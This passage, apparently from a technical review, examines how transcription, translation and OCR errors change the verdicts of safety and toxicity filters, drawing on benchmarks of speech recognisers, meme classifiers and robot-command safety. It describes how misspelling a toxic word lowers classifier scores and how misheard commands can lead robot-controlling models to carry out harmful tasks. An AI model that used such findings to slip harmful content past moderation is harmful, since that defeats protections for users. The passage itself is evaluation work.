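Strong language does not seem to be the reason, because hate and violence, where one would expect most of the slurs and threats, had some of the lowest error rates of the eight categories, and the rates did not rise steadily with severity. The general and self-harm categories stood out for their high error rates. Ivry and Watanabe think the wording in these two is inherently harder to recognise and expect the difficulty to persist in real speech. They had found that resynthesising harmless turns raised the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that the synthesiser did not cause the errors. But the unsafe turns also had new wording and often a new emotion, such as anxiety, and the synthesiser may have pronounced these turns less clearly.

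Another possible reason is that an unsafe remark is unexpected in a chat about cooking. Harrington and colleagues found that almost a third of the substituted words in the conversations they studied did not sound like the word the speaker had said. They suggest that the recogniser favoured a grammatical, predictable sentence over the sounds in the recording. If so, a recogniser would tend to replace a surprising threat with something more ordinary, though neither study tested this.

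These rates can be used to make a rough estimate of how many more harmful remarks a filter misses because of transcription errors. If a single word shows that a remark is harmful, and the recogniser gets that word wrong as often as any other, Whisper Large would get it wrong in about 2% of harmful remarks and Whisper Base in about 5%. If the filter catches 90% of remarks in which that word is transcribed correctly and 20% of the others, as in the first section's invented example, transcription errors would add 14 misses per 1,000 harmful remarks with Whisper Large and 37 with Whisper Base. For remarks about self-harm, Whisper Base would add 51 per 1,000. The estimate is too low if the words that show harm are rarer than average, and too high if most harmful remarks contain several such words.

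### How the safety scores changed

Ivry and Watanabe report a measure that they call sensitivity. In most of the literature that word means recall, but theirs is a difference between average scores:

> score drop at a severity level = average score of the safe conversations − average score of the unsafe conversations at that level
>
> sensitivity = the smallest of the five score drops

The mildest remarks normally produce the smallest drop, so sensitivity shows how well a model separates them from harmless talk. A sensitivity of zero means that the model gives unsafe conversations at some level of severity the same average score as safe ones. A negative value means that it scores those unsafe conversations as safer than the safe ones.

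With correct transcripts, Llama had a sensitivity of 0.457, the highest of any model in the main comparison. This fell to 0.282 with Whisper Large's transcripts and 0.288 with Whisper Base's. Llama's ability to rank the five severity levels hardly changed. The share of the ten possible pairs of levels that its average scores put in the right order fell from 0.941 to 0.924 with Whisper Large and 0.918 with Whisper Base.

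Sensitivity depends on the scores of the safe conversations as well as the harmful ones, and Whisper transcribed both. Llama's sensitivity could therefore fall by 0.175 without Llama missing 17.5% more remarks, or even any more. The invented figures below show two ways the gap could shrink by about as much as Llama's did.

| Invented example | Safe conversations, average score | Mildest unsafe conversations, average score | Gap |
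|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcripts | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Machine transcripts, evidence lost | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Machine transcripts, safe talk looks worse | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

A filter that flags every score below 0.5 would miss many more unsafe conversations in the second row than in the first. In the third row, it would miss no more than in the first, but it might flag more harmless conversations. The number of additional misses in the second row depends on the threshold and on how widely individual scores spread around the average. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter might still catch nearly all the unsafe conversations in that row.

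Llama also received different instructions for Whisper's transcripts than for the correct ones. For each kind of transcript, Ivry and Watanabe tried five sets of instructions and used the set that gave the highest sensitivity. This difference is unlikely to explain the fall. The set used with Whisper's transcripts was the best of the five for them, so keeping the set used with the correct transcripts would probably have produced a fall at least as large.

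The classifier's instructions and the position of the unsafe turn affected sensitivity about as much as transcription did. Changing the instructions moved some models' sensitivity by as much as 0.4. On correct transcripts, Llama's sensitivity differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last in the conversation. A developer who already uses an expensive recogniser could therefore gain more from rewriting the classifier's instructions than from perfect transcripts.

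### Models that did not follow the pattern

Three of the audio language models went through a separate comparison, in which their sensitivity changed in different directions.

| Sensitivity | Correct transcript | Whisper Large | Whisper Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, transcript only | 0.080 | 0.015 | −0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, transcript only | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, transcript and sound | 0.090 | 0.127 | 0.143 |
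| MiniCPM-o 4.5, transcript only | −0.127 | 0.226 | 0.213 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity was already weak, and transcription errors removed most of it. Unlike Llama, it also got worse at ranking severity. It ordered all ten pairs of severity levels correctly with correct transcripts, but only four with Whisper Large's. When it also received the audio, it still ordered eight pairs correctly, although its sensitivity fell just as far. Qwen2.5-Omni barely changed when it had only the transcript. When it also had the audio, it became more sensitive as the transcripts got worse, possibly because it relied more on the audio.

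MiniCPM-o 4.5 unexpectedly did better with Whisper's transcripts than with correct ones. With correct transcripts, it scored unsafe conversations at one or more severity levels as safer than the harmless originals. It scored them as less safe when it used Whisper's transcripts, and it put most of the severity levels in the right order.

These figures are not comparable with Llama's, because the same model can score very differently in the two comparisons. Given correct transcripts, Audio Flamingo 3 had a sensitivity of about 0.28 in the main comparison and 0.037 in the other. The direction of each change is therefore more informative than its size, and small changes, such as Qwen2.5-Omni's from 0.029 to 0.037, may be due to chance.

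Sensitivity was higher with Whisper Large than with Whisper Base for Gemini, and slightly higher for MiniCPM. Whisper Base gave slightly higher sensitivity for Llama and for Qwen2.5-Omni with sound, despite its higher word error rate.

### Do a few lost words explain the fall?

Ivry and Watanabe attribute Llama's fall to the loss of a few decisive words, and the preserved ranking fits this explanation. If errors erase the evidence from a similar share of remarks at every severity level, all the score drops shrink together and their order stays the same. But the order would also stay the same if machine transcripts compressed all of Llama's scores, so the ranking cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

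The size of the fall is harder to explain by lost words alone. If one word per remark carried the evidence and Whisper Large got it wrong at the average rate for unsafe turns, Llama's sensitivity would fall by about 2%, from 0.457 to 0.448. It actually fell by 38%. To cause that, Whisper Large would have to lose the evidence in more than a third of the remarks, roughly twenty times its average error rate. That is conceivable for slurs or drug names, since *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* found that recognition missed about a third of very rare words. It is much less likely for the mildest remarks, which presumably express slight unease in ordinary words.

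The small number of errors supports the same conclusion. If an unsafe turn averages 20 words, a word error rate of 1.95% means 39 errors per 100 turns. To cause a 38% fall, nearly every error would have to remove the evidence from a different turn. If turns average 40 words, about half of the errors would have to do so.

On unsafe turns, Whisper Base made 2.7 times as many errors as Whisper Large, yet Llama's sensitivity fell no further with Base's transcripts than with Large's. That could happen if both versions got the same decisive words wrong and Base's extra errors fell on unimportant ones. A simpler possibility is that all of Whisper's transcripts differ from the scripts in some way that the word error rate does not count, such as punctuation or the division into turns. Ivry and Watanabe mention that the average error rate leaves out changes in turn structure.

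Lost evidence cannot explain why some models improved, because the only evidence of harm a machine transcript can add to the correct one is words invented by mistake. Ivry and Watanabe conclude that noisy text also changes how each model uses its scoring scale. Both effects can occur together, and for Llama the second may well be larger. They could be separated by repairing one class of words at a time, as Shapira and colleagues did. If restoring only the harmful words in Whisper's transcripts brought Llama's sensitivity back to about 0.457, the lost words would be the cause of the drop. If sensitivity stayed near 0.28, a developer should look at formatting and thresholds before paying for a better recogniser.

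### From synthetic to real speech

The recordings in this benchmark are easier to transcribe than most of what a platform receives. All the speech is synthetic English, with no overlapping speakers and little background noise or variation in accent. Each unsafe conversation contains only one unsafe turn, whereas real abuse often builds up over several, which gives a filter more chances to catch it. The judges are general-purpose models rather than guardrails trained for moderation. Most are small, and all are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model might recover a garbled word from its context, but not a remark that the recogniser left out.

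In at least one test, newer systems still do worse with transcripts than with audio. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), which tests whether voice systems act on how something is said, compared 23 systems using audio and using their own transcripts. Using audio reduced unsafe actions by 12 percentage points on average without adding unnecessary interventions, but that difference includes the effect of tone, which even an accurate transcript would have missed.

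Most measurements on real speech cover recognition but not the safety filter's decision. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading recognisers on eight public datasets of difficult speech, including accented, noisy, impaired and spontaneous speech and speakers of different ages. The recognisers had similar scores on standard benchmarks but differed widely on these recordings in accuracy and in how often they produced words that nobody had said.

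Even cooperative speakers in quiet surroundings can be hard to transcribe. CrisperWhisper got roughly 10% of words wrong in the Bradford and Leicester conversations, about twice Whisper Base's error rate on the unsafe synthetic turns. Under the same assumptions as before, a 10% error rate would mean 70 additional misses per 1,000 harmful remarks. In *Ain't Misbehavin'* (2024), a study of people talking to a tabletop robot, recognition errors affected 95 of 396 turns, or almost a quarter. The participants included non-native English speakers from varied backgrounds, whose speech the recogniser often transcribed wrongly. The robot's language model mostly stayed on topic anyway, and the study found no significant link between errors in the model's input and errors in its output. However, a filter may need one particular word, while a model can stay on topic with only the gist of a sentence.

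Medicine has the same problem with rare but serious errors. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2026) questions the use of word error rate to evaluate recognisers in conversations with patients. In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes that clinicians decide in advance which failures are critical, and that good results elsewhere should not make up for them. In his hypothetical example, a voice system that follows up Somali-speaking patients after surgery performs well on average but cannot be deployed because it misses one warning sign. Hussein has not tested the proposal. A moderation team could apply the same idea by listing the remarks its filter must not miss, such as statements of suicidal intent, and reporting how many of them it misses in each language.

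### Misheard commands to robots

If a robot that takes spoken orders misses a warning, the mistake can lead to a physical action. In *When Robots Mishear Us* (2026), Jia and Lemon added simulated recognition errors to the instructions in two existing robot safety benchmarks, SafeAgentBench and POEX. They found that these errors can lead the models controlling robots to accept and carry out harmful instructions. They also found that some errors keep a command's structure but make it ambiguous in a harmful way.

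*SafeAgentBench* (2024) gives language models household-style tasks in a simulated environment and checks whether they plan to carry out hazardous ones. Some instructions state the hazard explicitly, while others only imply it. An explicit hazard seems easier for a recognition error to hide, since a single wrong word can remove the dangerous object or action from the command. The robot may then do something harmless instead, which fails the user but isn't a safety problem. The error is dangerous when the command no longer appears hazardous but still leads to the harmful action.

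The strongest current models rarely accept harmful tasks when they receive the instructions without errors. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) includes two tests of how models respond to risks in a robot's surroundings. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the harmful tasks in either test, and GPT-6 Astra accepted 0.4% in one and 1.3% in the other. Several small models did far worse, and RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model designed for robots, accepted 83.5% in the second test. The benchmark does not include misheard commands, so we can infer little from these low rates about how the same models would respond to a transcript in which an error has hidden the danger.

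### Can a second model correct the transcript?

One possible remedy is to have a language model correct the transcript before it reaches the filter. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) applied this kind of correction to an Alexa service that guides people through recipes and home repairs. In thousands of real dialogues from 2023, 4.1% of utterances and 18.2% of dialogues contained at least one recognition error. Users often said short, predictable things such as "next" or "go back", so the error rate would probably be higher in free conversation.

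The corrector in that service has two advantages that a moderation filter may lack. It can use the user's current task to narrow down what they probably said. Alexa's recogniser also supplies up to five candidate transcripts of each utterance, so when the first is wrong, another may contain the right words. The corrector was meant to help the service take the action the user wanted, and success at that does not show that correction would improve a safety verdict.

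A corrector that works from the text alone has little evidence of an error unless it looks wrong in context. Substitutions that looked wrong in context made up only about 29% of all errors in the recordings that Harrington and colleagues studied. Even for those, working out what the speaker said is harder than detecting that a word is wrong.

Correction could also make a filter worse. A language model biased toward likely wording may replace a correctly transcribed threat with a more ordinary phrase, especially if the conversation had been friendly until then. This would repeat the bias toward predictable sentences that Harrington and colleagues suspect in the recogniser. Running the filter on all five candidate transcripts avoids that risk, because a harmful word in any of them can trigger a flag. It also causes more false alarms, because each extra candidate may contain a harmful word that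 nobody said.

A team considering a corrector can measure its effect by adding corrected transcripts to the substitution test. The team should count recovered remarks separately from newly missed ones, because the new misses may include the threats that were most surprising in context.

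## When do transcription and translation put harmful words into harmless speech?

Transcription errors can also make harmless speech look harmful. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, an early study of how often this happens, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) searched for taboo words in transcripts of 7,013 English-language videos from popular children's YouTube channels, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. They used YouTube's automatic captions, which come from Google's speech recognition, and transcripts of the same audio from Amazon's transcription service. In one video, "crab" became "crap". In others, a toy's "beach towel" became a "bitch towel", and "brave" became "rape".

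Ramesh and colleagues' list had 1,301 words. It combined a public blocklist with 76 taboo words that a field study had recorded young children using. To avoid counting ordinary words such as "pig", they dropped any that appeared at least five times in the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films for all ages. About 39% of Google's transcripts and 52% of Amazon's contained at least one word from the final list. Many of these words were harmless in context, such as Santa's "ho", so they also counted 16 words that are clearly unsuitable for children. Nearly one video in ten had at least one of these 16 words in a transcript. Most came from Amazon's service. The counts for individual channels add up to 813 for Amazon and 57 for Google.

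Two people then listened to 100 randomly chosen passages whose transcripts contained one of five such words, and found that nobody had said the word in any of them. Given the sample size, the word is unlikely to have been spoken in more than about 3% of all such passages. The errors tended to occur with background music, songs, baby talk, child speakers and people speaking English as a second language. Both services also produced text for some videos that contained no speech. Amazon attaches a confidence score to each word, but many of the taboo words had high scores, so ignoring low-confidence words would not have removed them.

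Ramesh and colleagues did not run a safety classifier, but a word list is a simple filter, and some commercial tools include one. A filter that blocked those 16 words would have flagged nearly a tenth of these videos, almost always wrongly. The rate would be much lower for short voice messages, which contain far fewer words for a recogniser to get wrong. A neural classifier might also use the rest of the sentence to classify a misheard "crab" as harmless, although the classifiers that Ghosh and colleagues tested did poorly on harmless speech containing trigger words.

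To correct these errors, Ramesh and colleagues hid each taboo word and had a language model choose a replacement from a list of words with similar spelling or sound. In "I love to eat ___ and lobster for dinner", the model should choose "crab". The best of five models restored the right word in 25% of Amazon's errors and 28% of Google's. The right word was among its first five guesses about 40% of the time, which could help a human editor. But the test included only errors that could be fixed by replacing one word. In 15% to 17% of cases, the model's first choice was another taboo word. Today's language models are far stronger and would probably do better. The video's images could also help, since a video about a crab usually shows a crab.

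### Sentences that nobody said

The taboo words in the children's videos often replaced similar-sounding words that someone had said. OpenAI's Whisper made a different kind of error, adding whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the recording. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured this on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and transcribed every segment twice in April and May 2023. Invented text usually differed from one run to the next while the rest of the transcript stayed much the same, so they used these differences to find suspect segments and then checked them by hand.

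Whisper invented text in at least one of the two transcripts for 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses invented text that is the same in both transcripts. In one case, a speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful, but their definition of harm is broader than that of most safety filters. It includes made-up names and illnesses, and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" that make the speaker sound like a YouTube presenter. A filter for hate or violence would not flag most of these, though a spam filter might flag an invented web address. The 19% that contained violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes are more relevant, and they amount to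 about 59 of more than 26,000 transcripts, or 0.2%. With the flag rates from the first section's hypothetical example, inventions at this rate would raise a filter's false positive rate from 1% to only about 1.1%. Koenecke and colleagues ran no classifier, so the real effect is unknown.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Pauses seem to be part of the reason. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. Longer pauses also predicted invented text even after the analysis accounted for aphasia, so the same problem could affect other people who pause often, such as very old speakers or people using a second language.

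These rates describe a version of Whisper that OpenAI has since changed. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after an update, only 12 still produced invented text. In a fresh sample of 250 segments, they found one new case. They also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI and found no comparable inventions. That comparison favours Whisper's competitors, because Whisper was already known to fail on these segments. Another service might have invented text in other segments.

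A later audit, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), gave Whisper's competitors a fairer test. It compared the same six companies' recognisers on 6,185 longer segments from the same archive of interviews, and again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of segments. Of the 56 confirmed cases, 53 came from speakers with aphasia. That is at least 1.2% of their segments and 0.2% of other speakers', a much wider gap than in the first audit. If a fifth of the invented text were violent or sexual, as in the first audit, about 2.3 in every 1,000 segments from people with aphasia would gain such text, compared with 0.3 in 1,000 from others.

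The audit appeared in 2026, but its transcripts date from October 2023, so it does not show how current recognisers behave. More recent evidence suggests that recognisers still invent words. When Harrington and colleagues studied British conversations in 2026, a variant of Whisper supplied words for most of the passages that the researchers could not make out.

Word error rate often does not reveal fabricated text, as Atwany, Waheed and colleagues warn in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025). If a recogniser added a ten-word threat to one in every hundred 16-word recordings, the rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points.

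### Whose speech do recognisers get wrong?

If recognisers make more errors on some people's speech, those people may also face more false alarms. Mei and colleagues found that all six recognisers they tested had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for other speakers. Across the six recognisers, the rate was about 12% for speakers with the mildest type of aphasia in the data and about 31% for those with the most severe. Whisper was the third most accurate recogniser for the mildest type and the least accurate for the most severe.

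How a tester prepares the transcripts can even change which recogniser ranks higher. When Mei and colleagues kept stutters and repetitions in the text, Whisper beat Amazon's recogniser on speakers with aphasia. When the researchers removed these, Amazon's did better. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about their preferences wanted the version without repetitions. A filter's developer may want something else, because the concern in moderation is whether either version makes a harmless speaker look abusive.

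More recent models also have trouble with some speakers. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names. Fifteen speech models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft got 44% of the names wrong on average. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives 39%. Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for those with a non-English primary language. The largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong.

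Lack of context explains only part of the problem. Some of the models accept written instructions, but even when Zhou and colleagues gave these models the full list of 29 names, their average accuracy was only 76%. Extra training on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings with varied pronunciations helped more, improving accuracy by nearly 60%, relative to the original models, for speakers whose primary language was not English. A platform could try the same approach with ordinary words and names that its recogniser often turns into slurs.

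The street-name experiment gives little evidence of how often transcription errors would cause false alarms. Zhou and colleagues did not run a safety classifier, and most wrong names would not trigger one. Transcribing "Font" as "Bont" sends a taxi to the wrong place, but the wrong name doesn't look like abuse. To cause a false alarm, a recogniser has to replace a word with a harmful one, and it has more opportunities to do so with speakers whose words it gets wrong more often.

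Errors can begin before transcription if a system must first identify the language. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) tested one model on three datasets of English spoken by non-native speakers. The model labelled 14%, 57% and 93% of the clips as English. It usually labelled the rest as the speaker's first language or a related one, such as Punjabi or Telugu for Hindi-accented English. If a moderation service used these labels to choose a recogniser, English speech could come out as unrelated words in another language. Some of those words might be offensive by chance, but the study did not transcribe or moderate the clips.

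The gaps between groups vary from test to test. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) examined models that write down individual speech sounds instead of words. On some measures, these models made more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers, while men and women had similar error rates. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two audio language models transcribed every accent tested about equally well, with word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. However, those recordings were synthetic and may have been easier to recognise than real accented speech.

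### Toxicity added in translation

A platform whose classifier works only in English may translate other languages first, and translation can add harmful words too. *Seamless*, the 2023 report on Meta's speech translation models, gives the example sentence "Hi I'm a dark-skinned sister." When it is translated from English into Portuguese, the speaker calls herself dark and stupid.

The Seamless team ran two toxicity detectors on both the source and the translation, so their results directly show changes in a classifier's output. ETOX, a word list, counts a sentence as having added toxicity if the translation contains more listed terms than the source. MuTox, a neural classifier, does so if the translation scores more than 0.5 higher than the source. The table gives the results for speech-to-text translation with SeamlessM4T v2, the newer of the two models they compared. MinTox is a method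 for removing added toxicity.

| Sentences with added toxicity | ETOX | ETOX, with MinTox | MuTox | MuTox, with MinTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences, into English | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| Ordinary sentences, from English | 0.37% | 0.08% | 0.41% | 0.39% |
| Sentences about people's identities, from English | 0.10% | 0.02% | 2.84% | 2.81% |

These averages include only the language pairs in which the model added toxicity, so the rates across all pairs would be lower. MinTox checks the translation for toxic words. If it finds any and the source has none, the system translates the sentence again with those words banned. In the Portuguese example, this removed "stupid" from the translation.

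MinTox removed about 80% of the added toxicity as measured by ETOX, but at most 7% as measured by MuTox. MinTox bans toxic words and ETOX counts them, so MinTox was bound to do well on ETOX. The small reduction measured by MuTox could mean that most added toxicity lies in the meaning of whole sentences, which MinTox does not address, or that MuTox was detecting something other than toxicity.

The third row of the table makes the second explanation plausible. On sentences about people's identities, MuTox reported added toxicity nearly 30 times as often as ETOX did. The translations may have been insulting in ways that a word list cannot detect. Or MuTox may have given a harmless mention of a social group a higher score in the translation than in the original. What counts as added toxicity depends on the detector, so these figures alone cannot separate translation errors from classifier errors.

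Translation can also remove toxicity, so translating messages before moderation can make a filter miss harmful messages as well as flag harmless ones. When Meta's staff tried to provoke errors in SeamlessM4T v2, about a quarter of the toxicity errors they found were additions and 48% were deletions. In SeamlessExpressive, a related model that preserves the speaker's vocal style, 56% were additions and 28% were deletions. The testers did not use the same inputs for both models, so the figures do not show which is safer.

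### False alarms that better transcripts do not prevent

None of the speech recognition studies above measured how often a safety classifier flagged the faulty transcripts. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, ran classifiers on both machine transcripts and corrected ones. They used 1,954 English and Spanish clips from the MuTox dataset, each 2 to 8 seconds long. Three people per language listened to the clips, marked the toxic ones, and noted any mention of a social group, such as women or Muslims. They also checked each transcript against the audio and corrected the 21% that contained errors.

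Bell and colleagues then carried out a substitution test with three classifiers that receive only text: ETOX, a text-only version of MuTox, and Detoxify, a neural classifier trained on online comments. They measured overall performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Correcting the transcripts slightly raised F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. But the false positive rate on clips that mention social groups barely changed. Bell and colleagues conclude that the classifiers caused these false alarms and that improving the classifiers would reduce bias more than improving transcription would.

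In one of their Spanish clips, the speaker describes someone as a very bad person who killed many Jews. The annotators marked the clip as harmless because the speaker is condemning the killings, but even a perfect transcript contains both the killing and the name of a group that is often a target of abuse. A classifier that has learned to associate such names with abuse may therefore flag it. ETOX and the text-only MuTox had higher false positive rates on clips that mention a group than on other clips, while Detoxify had a lower one. The text-only MuTox also did worse in this respect than a version that received the sound.

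The result does not contradict the studies of invented words, because the experiment was not designed to detect such words. If a recogniser added violent or sexual text to 0.2% of recordings, as Whisper did in 2023, only about four of the 1,954 clips would contain any. This comparison of false positive rates used only the clips that mention a group, so it would include even fewer. Corrections might have prevented a few false alarms elsewhere, but the effect would have been hard to see.

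The two kinds of false alarm affect different parts of the formula for the false positive rate in the first section. Invented words raise the share of harmless items whose transcripts contain a harmful word, and a better recogniser can reduce that share. A biased classifier flags too many harmless items even when their transcripts are correct. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 8% of correctly transcribed harmless clips that mention a group. The recogniser adds a harmful word to 0.5% of such clips, and the classifier flags 60% of those. The false positive rate is then about 8.3%, and perfect transcripts would reduce it only to 8%. If the classifier flagged only 0.1% of the correctly transcribed clips, perfect transcripts would reduce the rate from about 0.4% to 0.1%.

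Better transcription therefore helps more where the classifier is already accurate or where the recogniser makes many errors. Children's videos may be an example of both, since people in them should almost never say anything on a short list of strong words. Bell and colleagues expect it could also help more in languages with less training data, where recognisers are weaker. Their evidence covers only two widely spoken languages, and they did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The annotators agreed unanimously about toxicity on only 66% of the clips in the first round, and the count of false positives depends on how they resolved the rest.

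A moderation team can find out what causes its false alarms by listening to a sample of wrongly flagged recordings. If nobody said the word that triggered the flag, the speech recogniser caused the error. If someone did say it and meant no harm, the team needs a better classifier or more context.

Fixing the recogniser alone could increase false alarms for some speakers. Bell and colleagues cite research showing that many text classifiers are more likely to label African American English as toxic. A recogniser that replaces dialect with standard English may remove some of the features that trigger these labels, while a more accurate one would keep them. Reclaimed slurs pose a similar problem, because an accurate transcript contains the slur but usually doesn't show who is using it or to whom. Bell and colleagues' annotators could not settle one such case even after listening to the recording.

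## What changes when the text is read from an image?

A filter for memes or screenshots usually begins with OCR. *Hate Me Not* (Rajput, Rai and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical design, which sorts Indian political memes into hateful, satirical and harmless ones. The program enlarges small lettering, reduces visual noise, straightens tilted text and converts the image to black and white so that the letters stand out. An OCR service then extracts the words. One neural network analyses the words, another analyses the picture, and a final stage combines their outputs to classify the meme. Simpler filters analyse only the text.

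A filter can lose evidence even when every step works as intended. In this design, a cleaning step deletes hashtags from the text, but a hateful hashtag was one of the three grounds annotators had for labeling a meme hateful.

### How OCR errors differ from speech errors

Speech recognisers usually produce real words even when they make mistakes. OCR errors can produce either non-words, such as "wornan" for "woman", or real words, such as "bum" for "burn". Non-words are easier to detect than incorrect real words, but a classifier may not recognise them.

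*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) measures such damage with the character error rate, which works like the word error rate but counts characters, including spaces. Even a low character error rate can leave many words damaged. If OCR gets 2% of characters wrong and the errors fall at random, it damages about 10% of five-letter words and 18% of ten-letter words. In practice errors cluster, because a program that misreads a font once will misread it again.

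*Revise* (2026), a method for correcting OCR output, distinguishes errors in characters, in words and in the structure of the text. Structural errors have no close equivalent in speech, because a recording has only one order, whereas OCR has to work out which line on a page comes next. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes the training of a Tamil language model, used an automatic score to find garbled text. Three of ten OCR documents that passed were two-column pages with the lines of both columns mixed together. Every word in such a text can be correct while the sentences make no sense. Chat screenshots and memes with several panels probably carry the same risk.

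OCR can also miss text entirely. *TeamHerald@CHIPSAL 2026* (2026), which classifies Nepali memes from their extracted text alone, reports frequent errors with decorative fonts, low resolution and complex layouts, often leaving words incomplete. OCR can pick up text that is not part of the message, too, such as a logo, a username or the time on a phone screen. In *BanglaMemeX*, Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) found third-party watermarks on 59% of the Bangla memes that had passed their earlier checks. One remedy is to keep only words with fairly high OCR confidence scores, but this may also discard a slur in unusual lettering.

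Researchers often remove these problems before they test a classifier. Sakib and colleagues discarded the watermarked memes and had people transcribe the rest. For *SAFE-MEME* (2024), annotators corrected the OCR output by hand. Results on such datasets can overestimate how well a filter would work on a platform, where it receives uncorrected OCR output.

### What OCR cost earlier meme classifiers

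Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 benchmark, supplies each meme's caption as text, so researchers who use it don't need OCR. Kirk and colleagues tested classifiers trained on this benchmark on 540 of its memes, using both clean captions and text extracted by the OCR program Tesseract. They also tested the classifiers on memes from Pinterest, again using Tesseract. The table shows the F1 scores.

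| F1 score | Facebook, supplied captions | Facebook, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Late Fusion (text and image) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT (text and image) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid (text and image) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| CLIP with a trained classifier (image only) | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

Late Fusion, the best of the classifiers that used captions, scored about 12 points lower on Pinterest memes than on Facebook memes with clean captions. OCR clearly accounts for only about 3 of those points, because only the first two columns compare the same images with the same labels. The other 9 have several possible causes. More of the Pinterest memes were screenshots or plain text, and OCR may have performed differently on them. The Pinterest labels were also unreliable, because Kirk and colleagues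 counted a meme as hateful if it came up in a search for something like "offensive memes".

The text-only classifier's score fell by 9 points, more than a fifth, when its text came from OCR. It could not use the image to compensate when the caption was garbled.

These figures are rough because the Facebook sample contained only about 200 hateful memes. If false alarms stayed the same, between 5 and 13 additional misses would explain Late Fusion's 3-point loss. The classifiers were also weak. A filter that flagged every meme in the sample would have had an F1 score of 0.54, higher than that of any classifier that used captions. OCR errors might lower a better classifier's score more, because it would catch more of the memes whose captions were read correctly.

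In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) also included OCR when they tested classifiers on deliberately degraded memes. The classifiers' macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, fell by as much as 10%. Some tests degraded the picture, with or without the text, so this figure does not measure the effect of OCR errors alone.

### Misspelled words and toxicity scores

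A few wrong characters can substantially lower a classifier's score. *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 2,380 typed comments that Google's Perspective service had scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Misspelling the one word that contributed most to each comment's score lowered the scores by 32% on average. Among the comments with the lowest original scores, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.33. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged every comment before the change and probably missed many of these afterwards.

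OCR errors can fall on any word, not just the most toxic one, so their average effect should be smaller than in the experiment. If OCR damaged the most toxic word in one comment in ten, the average score would fall by only about 3%, although the affected comments' scores would fall as much as they did in the experiment. Today's language models also handle misspelled words much better than the classifiers of 2019 did.

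Gong and colleagues then tried to restore the original words. For each string not in its vocabulary, their program found the real words closest in spelling and chose the one that best fitted the surrounding words. It restored the right word 84% of the time, compared with 32% to 71% for three existing tools, and brought the toxicity scores close to their original values. Some scores were higher than the originals because the program also corrected insults that the commenters themselves had misspelled.

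Correction helped much less with real misspellings. On 571 tweets containing them, it raised a hate speech classifier's average F1 score only from 0.727 to 0.737. Recall rose from 62% to 68% for racist tweets but fell slightly for sexist ones. In one sexist tweet, the program changed "kys", an abbreviation of "kill yourself", to "keys", and the classifier then misclassified the tweet. Another tool turned a misspelled "hate groups" into "ate groups". A corrector that looks only for unknown words would also leave "bum" in place of "burn", because "bum" is in the dictionary.

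There is less evidence that OCR errors cause false alarms. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), which describes how open training data for language models was prepared, found that existing classifiers gave high toxicity scores to some texts with many capital letters and characters garbled by OCR. These texts were in languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and French, so the classifiers may have been reacting to the language instead of the errors.

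### Offensive words in generated images

Image generators can now produce legible text, including insults and slurs. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, used five generators to make images containing offensive words, then ran OCR on the images and passed the results to the text classifier Detoxify. Detoxify flagged every one of the words when it received them from the typed prompts. When it received the OCR output, it flagged the following shares:

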